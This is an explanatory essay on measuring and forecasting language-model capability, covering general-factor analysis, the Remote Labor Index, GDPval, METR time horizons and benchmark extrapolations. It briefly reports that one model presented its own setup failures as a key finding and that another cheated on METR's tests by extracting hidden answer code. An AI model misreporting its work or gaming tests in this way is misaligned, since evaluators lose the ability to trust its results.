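If two tests draw at random on fractions p and q of a large set of independent skills, their scores will have a correlation of about √(pq). A single general factor with loadings of √p and √q would produce the same correlation. If every test used half of the skills, the average correlation would be about 0.5, similar to that in people, and if every test used 73% of them, it would be about 0.73, as Ilić and Gignac found for language models. The correlations alone therefore cannot distinguish one general ability from many narrow skills that the tests share.

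Different tests plausibly require some of the same skills from language models. Solving a word problem and fixing a program both require a model to read instructions, keep track of quantities and set out an answer correctly. Burnell and colleagues similarly explain that their three factors correlate because complex tasks usually need several abilities at once.

Which account is right may not matter for most claims about breadth. A model that has more of the commonly needed skills will do better on most tasks, even if no general ability underlies those skills. The difference matters for an unusual task that needs a skill the other tests do not use, because a model with a strong general ability should do well on it, while a model with many narrow skills may fail. Neither account covers how much training a model needed to reach its score, so a high general factor is not evidence of skill-acquisition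 efficiency.

### One ability or many projects

Greg Burnham applied a similar distinction to model developers in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. In his "deep" case, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In his "contingent" case, each ability takes separate work, but customers want all of them and developers have the money to provide them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases.

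Burnham looked for evidence in what remained after removing the general dimension. He used principal component analysis, a relative of factor analysis that finds the weighted sums of scores capturing the most variation. The first component captured about half the variation and gave every benchmark a positive weight. The second was barely distinguishable from noise, but models ranked high on it if they were good at operating computers and doing office tasks and relatively poor at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest were all Claude models from Anthropic, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

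Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models had not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. Burnham saw this as slight evidence for the contingent case. He thought developers' heavy spending on specialised training data was stronger evidence, though such training might still improve performance on other tasks.

Later results show the same specialisation. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude did better on software than their general scores would suggest. The shortfall in mathematics may be closing, since it was within one point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave GPT-6 Astra 166 overall, 170 for mathematics and 164 for software, where Claude Fable 5.1 led with 167. (Epoch has since refitted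 the index, which is why Astra ranked above 166 in October.)

These gaps are small compared with the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Developers' priorities therefore explain some of the differences between models released at about the same time, but little of the progress from one generation to the next. This does not show which of the deep and contingent cases is right, because all the leading developers might be paying to improve the same long list of skills.

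Burnham suggested testing models on something unusual that had not leaked into their training, and checking whether the results followed the general dimension. He saw that this would be difficult because outsiders do not know what the training contained. The games in ARC-AGI-3 come close to such a test, and models from three companies improved sharply on them during 2026. The deep case predicts this improvement, but the evidence would be stronger if developers had had no chance to practise on similar games.

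### A checklist of human abilities

The Epoch index compares language models with one another. The definition of AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues compares them with a well-educated adult on ten abilities chosen in advance, so it can reveal an ability that every model lacks. The abilities, worth 10 points each, come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from over a century of factor analysis of human test results.

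| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge accurately and fluently | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The tests of long-term storage include recalling the gist of a story and continuing to follow a user's correction in later sessions. The retrieval tests measure how readily a system produces ideas and whether it avoids making up facts. Many of the tests are easy for people, yet GPT-5 passed only about half of them.

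Three of the ten abilities did not improve between GPT-4 and GPT-5, although GPT-5 is more than one unit higher on Ho and colleagues' scale. If one ability governed everything a mind does, all ten should have risen. For memory, at least, the reason is probably that a model's weights stay fixed during use, so better training on mathematics or reading gives it no way to store what happened yesterday.

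Psychologists can estimate a person's overall ability from a few tests because human abilities, including a working long-term memory, usually occur together. GPT-5's scores show that a language model can have some of these abilities without the others. Ilić and Gignac also expected the scores of the models they tested to fall into four groups taken from a theory of human intelligence, but the data did not fit those groups. Finding a general factor among language models therefore doesn't justify inferring from a few high scores that a model has the other abilities a person with those scores would have.

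The total of 57% also hides much of this unevenness. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that a plain average lets excellent performance in one area make up for no ability in another. With a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both get zero overall because each scored zero for memory storage. That seems too harsh, since it would show no progress between them. The right way to combine the scores depends on the use. Being unable to store memories hardly matters for answering a single question, but it could prevent a system from learning a job over several months.

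The published scores are from October 2025, and several generations of models have appeared since. To score a current system, an assessor would also have to decide how much outside help it may use. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that the definition does not state whether performance in response to prompts is enough. A system with a harness that keeps notes between sessions might pass some of the memory tests even though the model inside it stores nothing.

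## Performance on real work and research

Hendrycks and colleagues tested ten abilities separately, so GPT-5 could get full marks for mathematics and zero for memory. Paid work combines abilities. For example, a floor plan needs correct measurements, a readable drawing and a file that opens, and a failure in one can make the others useless. In the autumn of 2025, two groups of researchers published tests built from paid work, and their results seemed to contradict each other.

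### Two samples of paid work

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected whole projects, mostly from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. They left out work they could not test fairly, such as photography at a particular place or anything that requires talking to the client or working in a team. They kept 240 projects in 23 categories, including architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. Each consists of a brief, the files needed for the job and the work a professional delivered. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

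An AI agent receives the brief and the files. Three people then compare its work with the professional's, and the majority decides whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The researchers first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, tests models on tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US output. The tasks are based on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Examples in Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* include legal briefs, slide decks and sales forecasts. Expert graders compare a model's work with a person's without knowing which is which, and rate one as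 better than, as good as or worse than the other.

On GDPval, the best models were already approaching the experts' performance. On the Remote Labor Index, the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects, and GPT-5 completed 1.7%.

Most of the gap between results on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index probably comes from the kind of work each tests. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval's tasks as ones that many professions share, such as writing, searching the web and administration. Projects in their Remote Labor Index often involve sound, video or three-dimensional models, which an agent has to open and inspect to find its mistakes. The grading may also contribute, because evaluators on the Remote Labor Index know which work is the professional's.

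Agents often failed for reasons that had little to do with expert knowledge. Mazeika and colleagues found that 36% of the deliverables were incomplete and 18% had corrupted or unusable files. One video lasted eight seconds when the client wanted eight minutes. Ethan Mollick's *Real AI Agents and Real Work*, published on One Useful Thing, reports that models also lost to people on GDPval mainly because they formatted work poorly and followed instructions imprecisely, rather than because they made factual errors. Mollick, a professor, adds that GDPval measures tasks, not jobs. A system that could write his annual reports still could not teach his classes.

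### From 2.5% to 41.3%

Less than a year after the first results, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that Claude Fable 5 had completed 15.8% of the projects. Some of the rise is due to the harness, which the center, the index's co-developer with Scale AI, had also improved. Agents now had up to 24 hours per project and a desktop with over 30 professional applications, and a second agent criticised each draft as a demanding client would.

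In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%. The table lists scores from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* alongside the same models' results on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard reasoning test covering many academic subjects.

| Model | Remote Labor Index | Humanity's Last Exam, with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 74.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 67.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 57.2% |
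| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 65.6% |

Out of 240 projects, 2.5% is six and 41.3% is 99. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra differ by one project, although they are more than ten points apart on the exam. Fable 5.2 beat Fable 5.1 by less than nine points on the exam but completed more than twice as many projects. Exam scores would have poorly predicted how much more work the newer model could do.

The gap between 74.2% and 41.3% is harder to interpret. Each exam question is scored separately, while a project fails if any important part of it is bad. As with exact-match scoring, gradual improvement can therefore produce a steep rise in the score. If every project had ten parts that all had to be acceptable, and failures were independent, raising the success rate on each part from 69% to just under 92% would raise the automation rate from 2.5% to 41.3%.

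The index compares one system with a different specialist for each type of project, so matching them all would take more breadth than any one person has. Few people could design an engagement ring, animate an advertisement and draw plans for a bathroom. A typical professional who attempted all 240 projects might well do worse than Fable 5.2.

The Center for AI Safety found that models' success rates were no lower on projects that take people longer. Human working time was therefore a poor guide to difficulty for models, which is a problem for METR's time horizons because they rank tasks by that time. Models could finish some digital art or coding in minutes that would take a person hours, but they failed at transcribing music, which a skilled musician does quickly.

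### Trials at Epoch and OpenAI

In October 2026, Epoch AI, which maintains the capabilities index, tested whether models could do its own staff's work. It gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would set for an employee. Epoch would still have rejected or revised every piece of this work if a person had submitted it.

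The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that called for judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Epoch had removed basic chart-making from the trial because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try.

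Hong's later trial, which Epoch AI published on November 17, tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models, and none met the standard.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, gives new estimates for a less demanding test, how often the company's agents finish the research tasks that its staff choose to give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, agents working without human help completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

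OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. If they had learned which ones to keep for themselves, the success rate would rise even without better agents. Because researchers choose what to delegate, the 46% figure is not the share of all such research that agents could do. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that researchers still complained about the agents' judgement. When asked about certain ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited people, but they said that OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

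Models did less well on a test of original research described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). The models had to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. After experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing, the best attempts achieved 15% of the improvement that the human researchers' technique had produced.

Such uneven performance is usually called "jagged". *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to models that match experts on many hard tasks but fail others that most people find simple. People's abilities are also uneven, but more predictably so. An engineer who can write the code that serves a model can probably also watch a training run for faults, so an employer can infer one skill from the other. OpenAI's agents were three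 times as successful at watching training runs as at writing the serving code, and a single score for general capability would not have shown which task they would do worse on.

These systems are therefore general in the sense that one model can attempt all of this work and do a fair amount of it well. But success at several parts of a job is weak evidence about the remaining parts, which limits their generality for an employer who wants to hand over a whole job. Unreliable help can still be very valuable. In a survey at OpenAI, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the best agents for three months.

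### Whether models can learn on the job

A language model loses corrections when the conversation ends, whereas a new employee who is corrected for drawing cluttered charts draws better ones the next month. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and others consider this lack of continual learning a major obstacle to replacing workers. They think people are useful at work largely because they keep building up knowledge of a particular job, and that a model that can't retain such knowledge cannot catch up, however able it is.

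The objection is serious for anyone who treats few-shot learning as a small version of human learning. A person who learns a rule from a dozen examples usually keeps some of it and builds on it. The Remote Labor Index does not test whether models do the same, because every project is a separate commission.

One reply is that a prompt can now hold far more experience than it could in 2020. Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 as able to work on loosely defined engineering problems for days. If an assignment fits into one long run, the model doesn't need to retain anything after the run ends. For longer jobs, a harness can store notes and return them to the model. GPT-6 Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 games showed how much a harness that preserves memory can matter.

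Some models also appear to improve with practice. *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* (Ou) describes a test in which models play the board game Earthborne Rangers ten times. Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first to get substantially better over the ten games. This contradicts the claim that these systems cannot improve through repetition at all. But ten plays of one game differ greatly from a year of office work, where feedback is slower and often vague.

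Notes help only if a model can work out what to write down. On Snorkel AI's test of related tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse with a notepad than with its earlier work left in the prompt. When Epoch asked Fable 5.1 for a graphic, the model had many examples of the house style but still included too much information. A better memory would not have prevented this, because the model had not learned the style. Hong and colleagues list picking up patterns from examples among the things models did worse.

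The other reply is that developers can retrain their systems. They can collect the systems' mistakes, train the next model on better examples, and give every user the result. In this sense AI systems have improved at work much faster than an employee does. Fable 5.2 completed more than twice as many freelance projects as Fable 5.1, and neither model had to remember anything between projects. But retraining is better suited to skills that many customers want than to one company's unwritten habits, which a developer could train on only if the company supplied data about them. The objection therefore limits automation most in jobs where much of the work is specific to the employer.

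### Proofs of open problems

In Epoch's trial, models failed at ordinary office work in the same year that AI systems solved open problems in mathematics. Open problems nearly rule out contamination, because nobody had a solution that could have leaked into the training text. A model may have read about every technique it used, but it still had to find a combination that mathematicians had not found. A proof also fails if one essential step is wrong, so these results show that AI can sustain a long and original argument, at least sometimes.

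Unlike most work, mathematics can be written so that an ordinary program can check it. A researcher or a model writes a proof in a formal language, and the program verifies every step. During training, the program can reward correct proofs without a person reading them. After training, a system can make a thousand attempts and keep the one that passes, so a low success rate matters less than it would to a client who sees only one attempt. The ARC Prize Foundation expected reasoning models to do well under these conditions.

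Mistakes can get through even in mathematics when no program checks the proofs. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published results from an internal model, with formal versions of many of the proofs. The Rundown AI reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, and that it revised 14 others. A program that checks formal proofs would reject a step that relied on such an error.

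Projects in the Remote Labor Index are hard to check automatically. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the index, adjusted it to match human verdicts on earlier models, and then tried it on two newer ones. Human evaluators passed 6.25% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the judge passed 17.9%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and untextured. A judge that did not open the 3D model would miss this. The judge ranked the systems in roughly the right order, so it could help track progress, but using it as a reward in training might teach a system to produce more convincing fakes.

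Proofs of open problems are therefore weak evidence that AI will soon be as good at design, management or choosing research questions as it is at proofs, because people have to do most of the checking in those areas. But AI has also improved at work that can't be checked automatically. The best score on the Remote Labor Index, where people grade work that no program can verify, rose more than sixteenfold in about a year.

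## Forecasts drawn from benchmark trends

Researchers have been extrapolating benchmark trends since 2020, the year GPT-3 came out. A forecaster can correctly predict when models will reach a certain score but badly misjudge what a model with that score can do outside the test.

### Extending GPT-3's curves

In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, Finnveden (2020) projected the few-shot scores of the eight models in the GPT-3 paper to much larger models. He sorted the benchmarks into 11 categories, corrected the scores for guessing, and gave each category equal weight in the average. Arithmetic had ten benchmarks, while the average category had between four and five, so GPT-3's sudden success at arithmetic had made overall progress seem to speed up. Weighting the categories equally made the speed-up much weaker.

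Finnveden plotted the scores against each model's error in predicting held-out text rather than against model size. Size would have been misleading because all eight models trained on 300 billion tokens, which was more than was efficient for the small models and barely enough for GPT-3. His choice assumes that two models with the same prediction error will do about equally well on benchmarks, even if one is small and trained on a lot of text and the other is large and trained on less.

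Finnveden fitted both straight lines and S-shaped curves to the scores. Scores cannot pass 100%, so a straight line must eventually fail, but noisy data from before the bend make it hard to predict where the bend will come. He treated the S-curves as his middle guess and thought they were more likely to be too pessimistic than too optimistic. He left out ANLI, the inference test on which only GPT-3 had begun to beat chance, because its scores fitted neither shape.

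The last step was to estimate the cost of training a model to reach a given prediction error. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its size, training data and computation. It gives the number of weights N and training tokens D needed to reach that error, and training then takes about 6ND arithmetic operations. Finnveden assumed that a dollar bought 2.4 × 10^17 operations. Training GPT-3 took 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3 × 10^23, operations by this formula, which would cost $1.3 million at that price.

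He concluded that near-perfect scores would require at least a thousand times more computation, at a cost of about $1 billion. He thought models would more likely than not reach them with 100,000 to a million times more, for $100 billion to $1 trillion at 2020 prices. Better algorithms might cut that to between $10 billion and $100 billion, and cheaper hardware over the next five to ten years might cut it by another factor of ten. Turning these costs into dates also required a guess about how soon a company would spend that much.

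### From test scores to human-level ability

Finnveden would not have been very impressed by a fine-tuned model that matched people on one of these benchmarks, because models often do so by exploiting accidental regularities in the questions. He thought it would mean substantially more if a single model matched people on nearly all of the benchmarks with at most 100 examples of each, since so few examples give a model less chance to find such regularities. That result would also suggest that the model could do many other tasks with as few examples, including some that people pay for, and then it would hardly matter how the model did them.

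If other questions from the benchmarks leaked into a model's training data, the point about accidental regularities is weaker, but the point about breadth still holds. Finnveden expected a model with near-perfect scores to be easy to adapt to customer service, scheduling and routine research assistance, but probably not to most human work. That distinction has been fairly accurate. GPT-5's estimated score on WinoGrande, one of the tests he used, is 93%, yet it completed only 1.7% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

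He also used the curves to check a forecast of when AI would transform society, a draft report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Her approach, often called the biological-anchors model, starts from an estimate of how much computation the human brain performs. It adds a factor of ten because artificial networks are probably less efficient, then converts the result into a number of weights. A scaling law gives the number of training samples that a network of that size needs. The cost of each sample depends on the task's horizon length, which is how much data it takes to tell whether a small change to the network made it better or worse. In rough form,

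$$\text{training computation}\approx 6\,N\,D\,h,$$

where D is the number of samples and h is the horizon length in tokens. For predicting text, h is 1, because every token shows at once whether the prediction was good. Learning how to learn might have a horizon 100,000 times as long. If a network needed 10^26 operations to match people at a task with a horizon of one token, it would need 10^31 for that one.

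Cotra's model assumes that a network needs about the same number of weights for short-horizon tasks as for long ones. GPT-3's benchmarks are short-horizon tasks, so the size at which Finnveden's curves neared the maximum score could serve as an estimate of the number needed for any task. This estimate was close to Cotra's median, which Finnveden took as some evidence that the median was about right. The agreement is less striking given that Cotra's 80% range ran from 3 × 10^11 weights, not much larger than GPT-3, to 10^18. The benchmarks also covered a small fraction of short-horizon tasks, and Finnveden was unsure whether horizon length was a coherent idea.

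### How the projections turned out

In two later posts, Finnveden (2023) added newer models to the graphs. By then researchers had found a better scaling law, known as Chinchilla after a DeepMind model:

$$\text{reducible error}=406.4\,N^{-0.34}+410.7\,D^{-0.28}.$$

Reducible error is the part of the prediction error that a larger model or more data could remove. Some error always remains because nobody can predict text perfectly. Google's PaLM had 540 billion weights and trained on 780 billion tokens. Its reducible error was about 0.23, with about 0.042 due to limited model size and about 0.192 due to limited data. Doubling the number of weights would lower the total by 0.009, while doubling the data would lower it by 0.034, and either would double the cost of training. PaLM's developers could therefore have got a better model for the same money by making it smaller and training it on more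 text.

This formula reflected a change in the training recipe and implied that reaching a given error would take less computation. Switching to it made the projection more optimistic before Finnveden added any new scores.

PaLM-2, PaLM's successor, was roughly on trend, and Finnveden's comments on PaLM from the year before applied to it about equally well. He took its size from a leak. GPT-4's average was also on trend, based on an outside estimate of 2 × 10^25 training operations. It scored above the trend on grade-school science questions, on it for everyday common sense, and below it on WinoGrande and on reading passages that require arithmetic. Finnveden had expected GPT-4 to beat the trend because its developers had better algorithms and had fine-tuned it.

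The forecasts predicted the average fairly well, but the test was easy. OpenAI had published GPT-4's results on only four of the more than 20 benchmarks, and those results were close to the ceiling, where almost any curve would be nearly right. The remaining progress was also harder to predict than it looked. Finnveden's updated S-curve implied that reaching an average of 90% would take about ten times more computation, and 95% about a thousand times more. One reader objected that how quickly models leave the bottom of a curve may be a poor guide to how they approach the top.

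Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) tested forecasts from benchmark trends on 36 models spanning a 100,000-fold range of computation. The researchers hid the larger models' results, fitted S-curves to the rest and compared the predictions with the hidden scores. Predictions of combined scores on large test collections were off by an average of six percentage points for models with ten times more computation. Individual tasks were much less predictable. The error was under 10% for over half of them but far larger for some, especially multiple-choice tests. The method also needs models that have already made some progress, so it is least useful for an ability that no model has yet shown.

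In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, applied similar methods to agents. They fitted a straight line from a model's release date to its Elo, a rating based on people's votes between pairs of answers, and an S-curve from Elo to the benchmark score:

$$\text{Elo}=c\cdot\text{date}+d,\qquad \text{score}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a\cdot\text{Elo}+b)}}.$$

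The table below gives their forecasts for January 2026. The first two rows show the percentage of tasks solved. On RE-Bench, a score of 1 matches a human expert's performance.

| Benchmark | Simple harness | Best public harness |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 54 | 87 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 55 | 66 |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.73 | no forecast |

The difference between the columns for SWE-bench is as large as the gain from years of progress in models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the benchmark's problems with the simple harness and 62.2% with the best one. A forecaster therefore has to predict how good both the models and the harnesses will be.

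Commenters on tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, give the best SWE-bench score as about 64% in April 2025 and 75% in August. That was almost exactly the pace needed to reach 87% in January, although progress on an S-curve slows near the top. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast AI progress, had forecast 85% by the end of August, which was ten points too high. On RE-Bench, Pimpale and colleagues expected models to match experts around December 2026, but their 95% range ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which is too wide to be of much use for planning.

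### When algorithms matter more than computation

A December 4, 2026 statement by Anthropic's chief science officer counts heavily against forecasts based on computation alone. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. That figure includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, where a reader added that the very strongest Claude models may still have used more.

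That is at most about 320 times GPT-3's computation, and only five times the estimate for GPT-4. Finnveden projected that near-perfect scores on simple language tests would take at least a thousand times GPT-3's computation. He had allowed for algorithms becoming 10 to 100 times more efficient within five years, but a forecaster who used the scaling law without such an allowance would have greatly underestimated what the models of 2026 can do.

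Pimpale and colleagues had already found a sign of this. When they predicted scores through Elo, the typical error was 0.095 starting from the release date and 0.197 starting from training computation. A model's release date reflects better algorithms as well as bigger budgets.

Finnveden plotted scores against prediction error, so a better algorithm lowers the error sooner without changing the curve, but a forecaster still has to predict the error. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed figures that OpenAI had published for 13 of its models, measured on its own code. The logarithm of perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that. A line drawn through the earlier years would have missed this sevenfold acceleration. Prediction error also leaves out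 reinforcement learning, as Kaplan points out, so two models that predict text equally well can now differ greatly in what they can do.

Computation still matters in other ways. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

$$\text{labour}^{0.55}\times\text{computation for experiments}^{0.45}.$$

Under this formula, a company that doubles its computation for experiments but keeps the same researchers makes progress 37% faster. Kaplan also calls computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Davidson (2026) adds, in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, that many new algorithms are worthwhile only in large training runs. In his hypothetical example, a technique improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 operations and by a factor of 4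 at 10^25. Whether the gain counts as better algorithms or more computation is then somewhat arbitrary. Kaplan's statement therefore undermines projections from the size of a single training run, but is compatible with progress slowing if companies had less computation overall.

The pace of progress has also changed. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as before. The change came at about the time reasoning models appeared. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that capabilities at Anthropic had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR probably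 attributes most of this speedup to AI's help with research. If that is right, the past rate is a poor guide to future progress, because AI's help grows as the models improve.

### Time horizons

Most benchmarks have a ceiling, and their percentages have no obvious meaning outside the test. METR's alternative is the time horizon, which expresses a model's ability as a length of human work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled professionals do a set of tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take. A model attempts each task six times. METR then fits a curve for the chance of success on a task that takes people a time t:

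$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/H)^{k}}.$$

H is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model should succeed half the time, and k sets how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. Task length is the time a person would need, and the model is usually several times faster on the tasks it completes. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, which implies a k of about 0.8. With these values, its predicted success rate is 98% on one-minute tasks and 26% on eight-hour tasks.

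| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

METR changed its tasks several times over this period, so the figures are not strictly comparable. The last figure comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November 2026 update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, as reported by Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

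*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. Faisal gives the latest doubling time as 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth per year instead of about threefold. GPT-5's horizon was just over four doublings short of a 40-hour week. Models would have reached that length in January 2028 at seven months per doubling, or in November 2026 at 3.6 months, which is close to when they did.

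Kwa and colleagues argue that the trend is useful even if every measurement is off by a factor of ten. A tenfold error amounts to 3.3 doublings, which shifts a forecast by 23 months at the old pace and 12 at the new one. The argument holds only if the error factor stays constant. If the measurements overstate ability by a larger factor as tasks get longer, the estimated growth rate is also wrong.

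In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a middle range of 15 to 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours in February, and Cotra raised her forecast to over 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). GPT-6 Astra's horizon, measured in November, was a working week, well above her original forecast and well below the revised one.

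### What a long horizon measures

By early 2026, METR had only 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and for many of them the human time was an estimate. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR warned that it could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours until it had added longer tasks. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model also cheated by exploiting faults in the tests, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answers. It did this so often that the result depended heavily on how METR counted those runs.

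Even a perfect measurement would apply only to a particular kind of work. METR's tasks mostly come with complete instructions and a program that checks the result, and the human completion times come from people who were new to the projects, as freelancers would be. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but from very different starting points. The November update included tasks that call for judgement, and models did much worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

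Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares projected horizons with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, projections for the same models were 33 times the horizon on OpenAI's own tasks and 41 times the horizon on Google's. For the best models of September 2026, the projected horizon was 26.7 hours, while the horizon on OpenAI's work was about 12 minutes.

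The projections were extrapolations from Epoch's capabilities index, not METR's measurements, and the 80% success threshold makes the gap look especially large. If a fifth of a company's tasks fail for reasons unrelated to their length, such as a vague request, no model can reach 80% at any length. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, so their 50% horizon on that work was probably a few hours, which is still far short of a week. Someone who used METR's chart to forecast when AI could do a researcher's week of work would have predicted too early a date.

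The horizon could also understate what models can do. Cotra points out that few year-long projects are a single long task. Large software projects are mostly collections of smaller jobs that different people can do in parallel. A model that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore be able to work on projects of any size, with some copies dividing up the work and others doing it. It would then need little further improvement to go from two-week tasks to year-long projects. Cotra doubts that this will work completely, because dividing a six-month project into pieces that need no knowledge of the whole might itself take two months.

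## How far forecasters moved, and how far they should have

In an online discussion of GPT-3 in 2020, one reader reported moving from a 50% chance of human-level AI within 40 years to a 50% chance within 10. Another said GPT-3 was about as good as they had expected, and reasoned that changing their forecast would mean they had misjudged GPT-2 the year before. Both had seen the same demonstrations but disagreed about how surprising they were, which determines how far a forecast should move.

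### Revisions from 2020 to 2023

In *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up*, the machine-learning researcher Irpan (2020) published one of the few forecast revisions that give both the old and new dates. He used AGI to mean a system that matches or exceeds people at 95% or more of economically valuable work. Irpan (2024) revised the dates again.

| Chance of AGI | Date given in 2015 | In August 2020 | In January 2024 |
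|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2045 | 2035 | 2028 |
| 25% | | | 2035 |
| 50% | 2050 | 2045 | 2045 |
| 90% | 2070 | 2070 | 2070 |

Irpan had settled on the 2020 dates before people began experimenting with GPT-3. He had underrated how much research tools improve, and learning from unlabelled data had advanced much faster than he expected. He also now attributed 65% of progress to computation, up from 50%. Machine learning had often surprised him in both directions, so he widened the gap between his 10% and 90% dates. GPT-3 prompted him to write the post, and he was struck by how many tasks it could do when prompted, but he did not think GPT-3 alone justified a radical change.

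In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) revised her forecast for transformative AI, which she had based on the brain's computation. Transformative AI means roughly AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She moved the year by which she gave it even odds of arriving from 2050 to 2040 (Stein-Perlman, 2022, *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*), and raised her probability that it would arrive by 2036 from 15% to 35%. She had assumed that AI would have to do nearly everything a remote worker does. The most important reason for the change was that she now thought automating most of AI research would be enough, because faster research would soon lead to AI that could do the rest. Scores on some benchmarks had also risen faster than forecasters predicted. But she wrote that few-shot learning was not much evidence about the kind of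 learning that mattered to her forecast.

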